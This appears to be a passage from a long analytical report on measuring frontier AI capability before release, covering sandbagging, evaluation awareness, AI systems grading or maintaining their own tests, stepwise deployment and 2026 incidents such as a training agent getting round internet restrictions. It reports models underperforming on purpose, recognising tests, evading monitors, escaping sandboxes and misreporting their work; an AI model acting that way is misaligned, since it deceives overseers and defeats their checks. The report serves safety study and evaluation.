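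Some evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what models do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI systems at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The horizon he derives from benchmark trends is 33 times as long, or nearly nine hours. His 16 minutes includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, so the ratio is rough.

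The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks than for research. Much research has no clear point of success, whereas an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try something else if it didn't. That makes hacking more like the tasks models do best, so a developer shouldn't conclude that a model is safe by dividing its cyber score by 33.

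## Checking that the result can be believed

Comparing a score with human working times, or with what novices manage without the model, only helps if the score reflects what the system can do. It doesn't if the system held back on purpose, and it may not if another AI system ran or graded the test. Both problems are hard to notice. A false low score looks just like a true one, whereas a failed sandbox usually causes trouble somewhere.

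### What a low score is worth

An AI system is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms on a test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system with very dangerous hacking skills that sandbags so that its testers rate it as a medium risk.

Similar results can occur without any plan by the system. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might only teach it not to show that knowledge. Training a model not to refuse openly could also make it give poor answers instead. And a dishonest developer could train a model to fail its tests.

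A little arithmetic shows how much this possibility weakens a low score. Suppose a weak model gets a low score 95% of the time, and a strong model that tries gets one 5% of the time. A weak model is then 19 times as likely as a strong one to produce a low score. Now let *s* be the probability that a strong model would sandbag. The ratio falls to

0.95 / (*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)),

which is about 2.8 if *s* is 0.3. A developer who began with even odds would be left with a 26% chance that the model is strong, instead of 5%.

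A good check would restore much of the lost evidence. If it caught 80% of sandbaggers and never flagged an honest model, a weak model would be ten times as likely as a strong one to get a low score and pass the check. But a developer can't do this calculation for a real model, because nobody knows *s* or how well the check works.

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in much the same way. The safety case argues that the model can't get away with *scheming*, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, because it passed only two of five stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that the reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate evidence that Gemini lacks top human-level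 stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use.

One of their objections was that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. Nobody can currently prove that, so the standard seems too strict. But it was reasonable to want some evidence, especially for this claim, because a model stealthy enough to scheme would also be good at hiding its stealth.

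### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

To test whether a detection method works, researchers need models that they know perform below their ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's real ability, then check whether another method recovers that ability without it.

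*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes other experiments from that period that used different methods. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could underperform selectively when instructed to. Tice and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's internals. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that something was suppressing its performance.

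These researchers knew which models had something to hide. Someone testing a new model doesn't, and may wrongly accuse an honest one.

### The auditing games

AISI ran a blind version of the experiment with colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, code-named Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a smaller model unless they received a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to attract suspicion. One sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

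A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar," which was one of the two sandbagging models.

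In the second phase the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. This time it got two right, catching Cedar and clearing one of the honest models, but it stopped suspecting Oak, which it had correctly flagged before. Training Oak on the capture-the-flag challenges would probably have exposed it, but the team ran out of time.

Five models are too few to support Taylor and colleagues' description of these results as worse than chance, since someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. The game does show that a skilled team with 240 person-hours can miss a sandbagger and still be confident in its verdict. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked, though one sandbagger still went undetected.

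The most useful result was that training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought both sandbagging models up to their full ability on it. Training on a different task didn't work, and neither did training against refusals. Some honest models also improved after a demonstration, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

A developer who wants to know *c*, the system's true capability, needs the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one. Whether the model held back on purpose matters for other decisions, such as whether to let it work unsupervised. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging, even though they can't reliably detect it.

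The method assumes that somebody has a correct demonstration. In the game, the blue team could get up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger model to use, and people may not have solutions to the hardest hacking tasks either. The method also assumes that the model responds to training like a password-locked model. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock.

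The games had other limits. The tasks had clear right answers, and the red team made both sandbaggers from the same base model. It also trained them directly to sandbag, so neither had to write out reasoning about its strategy that a tester might read. A real sandbagger that writes out its reasoning might be easier to catch.

### Signs in the answers

A check that takes less work would look for sandbagging in the answers themselves. Psychologists use a similar test on patients who may be faking a memory problem. The patient answers multiple-choice questions, and someone who really can't remember should do about as well as chance. A patient who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them.

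Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four choices each. If it were guessing, it would get about 25 right on average, and it would get 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time. It would get 5 or fewer less than once in 100,000 tests, so a score that low would be strong evidence that the model knows the answers.

But the small models told to underperform in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain positions in the list of choices rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% of the time. A tester could look for this uneven spread, but a more capable model might match both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a weaker one. The red team had trained Cedar to do much the same. These checks therefore work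 best against models that sandbag clumsily, which are probably also the least dangerous sandbaggers.

### Recognising a test

To do badly only on tests, a system needs *evaluation awareness*, the ability to detect when it is being tested. This ability also affects tests of propensity, because a system might behave well when it infers that somebody is watching, or badly when it infers that the situation isn't real.

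The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from about 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run at OpenAI. Filtering these mentions out of the training data doesn't necessarily prevent the rise. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by one of the researchers, describes a short run of anti-scheming training in which awareness went up even though the team had first removed every transcript that showed it.

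Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that during training meant only to improve their capabilities, OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about how someone might grade, reward or oversee them. They did this in tests of both capability and alignment, and even in games.

More recent figures don't rise steadily. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware, or it may have mentioned its awareness less often. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware. So the percentages give only a lower bound on awareness.

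Li and colleagues therefore gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly which were which. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

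Small choices in the method can change these scores. A set of questions that worked well for one model understated another's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. The models' answers also depended on which AI system had taken part in the conversation. In one comparison, every judge found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, but their real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble those of any one company's customers.

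They treat asking directly as a way to find an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they acknowledge nobody has tested. A model could sandbag on this test too, in order to appear unaware.

### Internal signals and more realistic tests

A tester can avoid relying on the model's honesty by examining its internal activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B could tell test prompts from real ones. The probes classified existing tests of deception as test-like, so those tests may already look artificial to the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals because tests that only observe behaviour are less reliable when a model can recognise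 them.

Researchers train probes on examples whose answers they already know, so they have to assume that the signal means the same thing in new situations. In AISI's auditing game, probes gave useful evidence about one sandbagger, but an honest model's habit of using double negatives also set them off. The blue team ended up not trusting the probes enough.

A tester with access to the model's internals can also suppress the signs of awareness and see whether the model behaves differently. But awareness may not be a single thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes a model that thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from one that thinks the user is testing its boundaries. One model, Qwen3-32B, was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply in the first case. A tester who suppresses both thoughts might make the model look more or less compliant than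 it would be in real use.

The other approach is to make tests look more like real use. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its automated testing tool, and used a classifier to make the simulated conversations more realistic. In tests on ten models, both changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness. This is worth doing, but there is a simple argument that it can't solve the whole problem.

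### The step from safe tests to dangerous use

A test of an untrusted system has to be safe, so testers limit what the system can damage. Useful work can't be safe in the same way, because a system that can repair a company's servers can also break them. *Bounding eval awareness of human level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this difference the "safe-to-dangerous" shift. The difference remains however realistic the test is, and a capable enough system might detect it. The system could then misbehave only when its power wasn't limited.

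Measuring whether a system can tell a test from real use has the same problem as measuring any other dangerous capability. Comparing its behaviour in the two requires putting it to real use, which nobody can responsibly do until they know it isn't scheming. A simulated deployment doesn't help much, because if it is safe, it is another test.

The system also doesn't have to be good at recognising tests in general. Suppose one real task in 1,000 contains something no tester could have faked, and the system can't distinguish the other real tasks from tests. Its AUROC would be 0.5005, almost the same as guessing. But if it handled a million real tasks a day, it could identify 1,000 of them as real with certainty.

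As a partial answer, the post proposes using people in place of the untrusted system. A team of human experts works in two kinds of environment, one resembling a test and the other giving them real power, such as internet access and the ability to run jobs on a computing cluster. They investigate to try to tell which is which. If they can't, a system of roughly expert ability probably can't either. The experiment is reasonably safe because only the people have the dangerous access.

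People may be worse than a language model at drawing conclusions from small clues in text. So the team would also train the untrusted model on transcripts of the experts' investigations, labelled with the right answers, and see how well it can classify new transcripts. The model takes no actions during this step. The proposal assumes that a model of about expert level can't resist this kind of training, as does the check for sandbagging.

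The main gap, as the post acknowledges, is that the model sees only what people chose to investigate, when it might have noticed a faint clue and followed it up in a way that never occurred to them. The experiment would also be expensive, and it wouldn't work for a system well beyond human ability. Some differences between people and models matter less. For example, people notice when a simulated customer replies too quickly, while a model may have no sense of how long a reply took. This makes the experts better at spotting tests, so the bound is more conservative.

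Even a successful result wouldn't rule out scheming, because a system could have other ways to decide when to misbehave. A commenter on the post argues that no practical number of tests can show how convincing the most convincing of a billion real situations will be. That seems right, so the proposal can show that a system would usually be unsure, but not that it always would be.

Mythos 5 tended to make the opposite mistake and treat real targets as simulated. This is still a risk, because a model that thinks real people are simulated can harm them without intending to deceive its testers.

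### When AI systems run the tests

AI systems also increasingly run the tests and grade them. In the Petri experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 took turns as the auditor, which questions the model under test. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded each conversation. This lets a developer run many more tests than its staff could read, but someone has to check that the graders are reliable.

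In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that its own models made the ratings. The models were therefore assessing how much of their developer's work models like them could do, which is one of the capabilities that developers most want to track. A model might overstate its role by taking credit for work that a person directed, or understate it by missing how much a person had relied on it.

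A model can also affect a test without grading anything. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In the system card's section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure, Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities."

Critics thought acknowledging the risk wasn't enough. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that Anthropic left the circularity unresolved, and *Claude Opus 4.6* describes most of the system card as "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. Neither offers evidence that the model tampered with anything. But even an honest model could distort a result, for example by fixing a crash in a way that counts unfinished runs as failures.

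### A weakness left for the next model

The review of DeepMind's safety case considers how such changes could add up over several generations of models. Suppose DeepMind uses a misaligned model to help maintain its testing software. The model loosens a scoring threshold, or adds a rule that makes a security scanner skip certain files. The change is small and looks normal, so a reviewer approves it. Months later, DeepMind tests a more capable model with the weakened software and concludes that the new model is safe.

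The reviewers call this circularity, because the company would be using AI to build the systems meant to constrain AI. They rate its plausibility as low to moderate, but rising. The scenario is hypothetical. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, had little contact with DeepMind, and didn't inspect its code.

They also describe a version that doesn't require a misaligned model. Engineers see an AI system do good work, check it less, and eventually stop understanding the software well enough to notice a mistake. The reviewers consider this highly plausible without strong oversight. It also seems the more likely of the two, since organisations gradually lose their understanding of ordinary software in the same way, without anyone intending it.

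Neither version requires the top human-level stealth that DeepMind's safety case treats as necessary for severe harm. The reviewers support this with two accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of a faulty software release. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases a bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it, and a bad change in a company's testing software could do the same.

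### Who checks the judges?

One check is to use judges from several companies, as Anthropic did with Petri. This assumes that the judges make different mistakes. Li and colleagues found mild support for this. Judges rated transcripts from their own family of models almost the same as those from others, with average scores of 0.498 and 0.521. But they were only judging whether the transcripts came from tests, so there was no obvious reason for bias. On one set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about most of the transcripts. People can at least use such disagreements to choose which cases to read.

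An older model that the developer already trusts could be the judge instead. A model too weak to scheme is unlikely to mislead anyone on purpose, and it can't have been influenced by a successor that didn't exist yet. But it also has to be strong enough to understand what it is grading. As new models improve, an old one becomes more likely to miss subtle sabotage or mistake a clever solution for a failure.

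People can also regrade a sample. Suppose AI judges have graded 10,000 runs and got five important ones wrong. If people check 300 runs at random, the chance that they see any of the five is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%.

A random sample is good for estimating how often a judge makes ordinary mistakes, but it can easily miss a few mistakes that would change the decision. Some of the review time is better spent checking every run that could move the model across a capability threshold, and adding some runs with known answers to test the judges. This assumes that people can recognise the right answer themselves, which becomes more difficult as the tasks get harder.

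The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case warn that evaluating the evaluators leads to an infinite regress. The regress can stop at anything simple enough for a person to check completely. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a few lines of code compare the model's answer with the hidden flag. A person can read those lines, keep a copy made before the new model existed, and use it to score the results again. This doesn't work for tests that require judgement, such as deciding whether a research plan is any good, which are the tests where developers have the most reason to use AI judges.

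## Moving from test to release in small steps

Even a trustworthy score describes only the system the developer tested, with the tools it had at the time. The developer can use the score to justify moving to a slightly stronger model, or giving slightly wider access to the same one, and then test again. This sequence also uses the other ways out of the circle. Outside evidence gives a rough ceiling on the first system's capability, a margin allows for errors in that ceiling, and containment limits the harm if the margin is too small. Testing the system then gives a better ceiling to replace the rough one.

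### Each result supports the next step

The reasoning works like a proof by induction in mathematics, which establishes a first case and then a rule for getting from any case to the next. The developer starts with a system so weak that nobody doubts the containment. It measures that system's capability, *c*₁, and builds containment for *f* times as much, where *f* is somewhat more than 1. The next test is safe if the next system's capability, *c*₂, stays within that limit. In general, the developer needs

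*c*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *f* × *c*ₙ

at every step.

Capability must not grow by more than the margin between one test and the next. No test can confirm this in advance, because a test only measures a system that already exists. The developer has to estimate the growth from how much earlier models improved from one to the next, and such estimates were repeatedly too low for cyber ability in 2026.

Small risks also add up over many steps. If each step has a 2% chance of overshooting the margin, the chance of getting through 20 steps safely is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If capability grows smoothly, smaller steps should each be less risky. If it grows in jumps, testing more often will let the developer notice the jumps sooner but won't make them smaller.

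When a developer widens access, the model stays the same but more people try more things with it. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no small team, however skilled, can find everything in a model that internet users will find after release, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for this.

A developer that widens access gradually can usually withdraw it if problems appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that a limited number of OpenAI staff were using. It failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs rather than just single actions, and then restored limited access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw access,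 because other people keep their copies.

### How long a result stays useful

A result goes out of date as models improve. Suppose that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every *T* days. It reaches *f* times the last measured level after

*t* = *T* × log₂ *f*

days. If the containment suits 1.5 times the last measured level, log₂ *f* is about 0.585. A doubling time of four months then allows about 71 days between tests. METR's estimate from January 2026, a doubling every 89 days since 2024, allows about 52.

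The interval is only as accurate as the estimate of *T*. When AISI shortened its estimate for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7, the interval for the same margin fell from about 142 days to 84. A developer that used the older figure in November to plan its tests would have scheduled the next one almost two months too late.

Test errors also reduce the margin. If the model's true capability is 1.25 times the measured one, containment built for 1.5 times the measured level is 1.2 times as strong as it needs to be. The interval shrinks to about 32 days with a four-month doubling, or 23 with an 89-day doubling. If the true capability is 1.5 times the measured one, there is no margin even on the day of the test. An error of this size is realistic, given how much METR's 80% time horizons depend on the choice of curve.

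Being able to complete long tasks is also different from being able to break out of a sandbox. The 52- and 71-day figures can therefore help check whether a testing schedule is plausible, but they would be a poor guarantee.

### What developers' policies ask for

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three developers. The policies typically called for tests during training, before deployment and after it. These are the right stages, but the gap between tests depends on what triggers a new test under each policy.

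OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute is the amount of computing, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a training run uses computing power at a steady rate, the last doubling takes up the second half of the run. In a 90-day run, the final two tests would be 45 days apart, which is shorter than either interval above. This comparison is loose, because a doubling of effective compute may not produce the same gain as a doubling in task length.

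OpenAI's later rules depend more on what the company wants to do with a model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally and, for the risk that a model evades human oversight, to some internal models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

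Reviewing a model before it gets more access makes sense, because that is when a mistake becomes more costly. But a model can also become more capable within a stage, for instance when employees give it better tools, so the developer needs a time limit as well. Public releases alone would have been too far apart in autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 75 days later. (OpenAI did test a model in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released.)

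### GPT-6 Astra from August to September

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a limited release less than a month after it came to suspect that the model had Critical cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule this out, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. For containment, it assumed that Astra might be Critical. It paused work that didn't meet the new controls and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and tests.

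OpenAI was already being more careful with training because of the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI applied stepwise testing to training, using smaller runs to find out how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This took a lot of computing power, with monitoring alone using about 20% as much as the monitored models.

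By 1 September, OpenAI had measured enough to rate Astra as Critical. It cited expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a hardened web browser and, on a hardened operating system, gave an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI had made several important decisions before it reached that conclusion. The controls and the pause of 7 August were cautious, since OpenAI would have lost only time and money if Astra had turned out to be weaker. But it had trained the model to this level before it knew that it needed stricter controls. On 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, although nobody could yet measure what those versions would be able to do.

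OpenAI did decide to release Astra after measuring its capability. But Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so Astra's Critical rating sets no upper limit on its ability. The release therefore depended on the safeguards, which OpenAI had tested separately. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

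That is a big improvement, but it wouldn't stop a patient attacker by itself. If attempts were independent and each got through 8.5% of the time, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Besides refusals, OpenAI uses filters and looks for abuse across an account's conversations, so a suspicious account may not get eight attempts.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned task. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation that included "honeypots", tempting targets that were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, however, Astra completed far more attacks on out-of-scope targets than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI had modelled its honeypots on the Hugging Face breach, so its result is better evidence that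 Astra wouldn't repeat that breach than that it would stay within its limits elsewhere.

The limited release began on 3 September without the strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers would get those functions first, and vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

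OpenAI used traffic from one step to help predict behaviour in the next. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour from a simulated deployment with the company's internal coding traffic, and also includes outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research. Employees' coding sessions probably resemble those of outside programmers fairly well, but they are a worse guide to what a criminal would ask for.

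### The incident in training

The first step used to be testing a finished model, but testing now has to start during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of an agent that got round the company's internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. The agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches didn't help, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and most of them contained clues from the task.

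Asking a chatbot for help did no obvious damage, but the incident mattered because OpenAI already had a safety case for the run. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The monitoring did raise an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

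OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it wouldn't resume training the model involved. The reward signal had already penalised this behaviour correctly, so rewarding the wrong thing doesn't fully explain the incident. During training, a model can still try things that the training is meant to discourage, so containment has to hold in the meantime.

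This means that the problem of measuring before deployment begins during training. A training run changes the model's capability while the model is acting, so a test result from the start of the run becomes less informative as training continues. The developer needs an upper limit on the capability of the strongest version the run might produce before the next test. If the developer can't justify a limit for the whole run, it can stop at a checkpoint, test that version, and approve only the next stretch of training.

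### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making something like this a requirement. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because AI models develop new kinds of complexity at each level of capability and are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

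The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers would check training tasks for ways to cheat, keep records that agents can't alter, and set limits on signs that a model recognises tests. A run that exceeded those limits couldn't go ahead. An urgent alert would contact a person and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to justify using or releasing the model on other grounds.

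They also recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes, after analyzing whether doing so is safe. An earlier checkpoint can show where containment needs strengthening before a later one runs in it. This makes sensible use of the small difference between the two, but it again depends on the later checkpoint not being much better at finding flaws than the earlier one.

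Critics found the proposal useful but incomplete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks that even following it fully wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count blocked attempts to get around the controls as incidents, which would give developers more warning before an attempt succeeds. He also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to keep incidents down. Heelan would let a company train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems.

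Heelan's rule is fairer to outsiders, who haven't agreed to take any risk. But no developer could satisfy it literally, because no sandbox is guaranteed to work. A workable version would require strong evidence before training continues and make the developer pay for any damage, as long as the possible damage is small enough to pay for.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, less than a month after it had released GPT-6 Astra. The company said this wasn't one of the models whose training it had just paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model had regressed in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that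 might be unsafe.

Those are failures of propensity. Capability mostly rises from one version to the next, so a developer can at least estimate a doubling time, but good behaviour has no such trend. In early September OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Its successor did worse on the same kind of test, though OpenAI presumably hadn't meant to make it less honest. A developer therefore can't assume that a predecessor's good result holds for a stronger version, and has to test propensity again each time.

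Holding the model back also shows that a developer can decide at one step not to take the next. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. If that was the reason, the decision is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a model that customers would love but that failed a safety test.

### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and reported that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit"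 while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that only a stronger model would find.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

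In November OpenAI also said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of the order. This improves the stopping mechanism, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people need to decide. On 20 September, confusion over whether to stop the run seems to have been much of the problem. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert as false within 30 minutes.

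The next public step came on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on a test of recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The success rate was 1.7 times as high, and the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 2.5 times as high. So even after the fact, it isn't clear whether a margin of 1.5 would have covered the step.

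Tests by Irregular were more reassuring. No model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved, which gives testers some basis for an upper limit on the models' capability. OpenAI still tightened the default limits on cyber help, and accepted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. If such models speed up AI research, *T* will fall, shortening the safe interval between tests. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes findings from OpenAI's system card that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer who moves in steps needs each measurement to be about as reliable as the last,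 but these findings suggest that measurement may be getting harder.

AISI published an important outside result, GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, about two weeks after the model's public release, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. OpenAI had already classified the model as Critical and restricted it accordingly, so an earlier result might not have changed the decision. It would have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had classified the model lower.

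### Sudden abilities and new tools

The most serious objection to moving in small steps is that an ability can appear suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The post concludes that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less, so it argues for OpenAI's original rule of testing at every doubling over Anthropic's less frequent tests.

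A test at every doubling would give at least two readings during a fivefold increase. That might be enough to notice the change, but it might not, given how suddenly OpenAI's models went from failing Zero Energy to solving it. Frequent tests help with such sudden changes only if they include milder tasks that would show partial progress.

A model can also gain an ability without further training when someone gives it a better tool or harness, as Google's Naptime project did for GPT-4 Turbo. Inside the company, the developer can treat each new tool as a separate step and test again before giving it to the model. After release, customers build their own tools without asking, so the margin for a public release has to be larger than the margin for the next internal test.

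### Too little time to test

Testing also uses up some of the interval it is supposed to protect. Outside testers may need weeks but get only days, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer then needs time to act on the result. After finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI took three weeks to put new requirements in place and restart its large training run.

Suppose the test takes two weeks and the stronger containment takes three. Let *L* be this total delay of 35 days and *I* the interval between the start of one test and the start of the next. The containment has to cover all the growth until its replacement is ready, so

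*f* ≥ 2^((*I* + *L*)/*T*).

With a margin of 1.5, *I* can be at most 36 days if capability doubles every four months, and 17 days if it doubles every 89 days. A developer that wants to test every three months would need a margin of about 2 at the slower rate, or 2.7 at the faster one.

Giving testers less time makes the schedule look easier to meet, but a rushed test is more likely to underestimate the model. A developer would do better to pause training until the results are in, since these intervals apply only if capability keeps rising during testing. It can also let outside testers start on an earlier checkpoint.

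### Why developers skip steps

A company that delays a release risks losing business to competitors that don't. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Despite this pressure, OpenAI cancelled a release and paused its most valuable work that autumn. But the pause lasted 11 days, and a pause of several months that benefited a rival would be much harder to justify.

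OpenAI (2026) responded on 30 November with a proposal for shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each agreed threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If every leading company had to stop at the same points, none would fall behind the others by stopping.

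The companies would also need a common measure of how far along their models are. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

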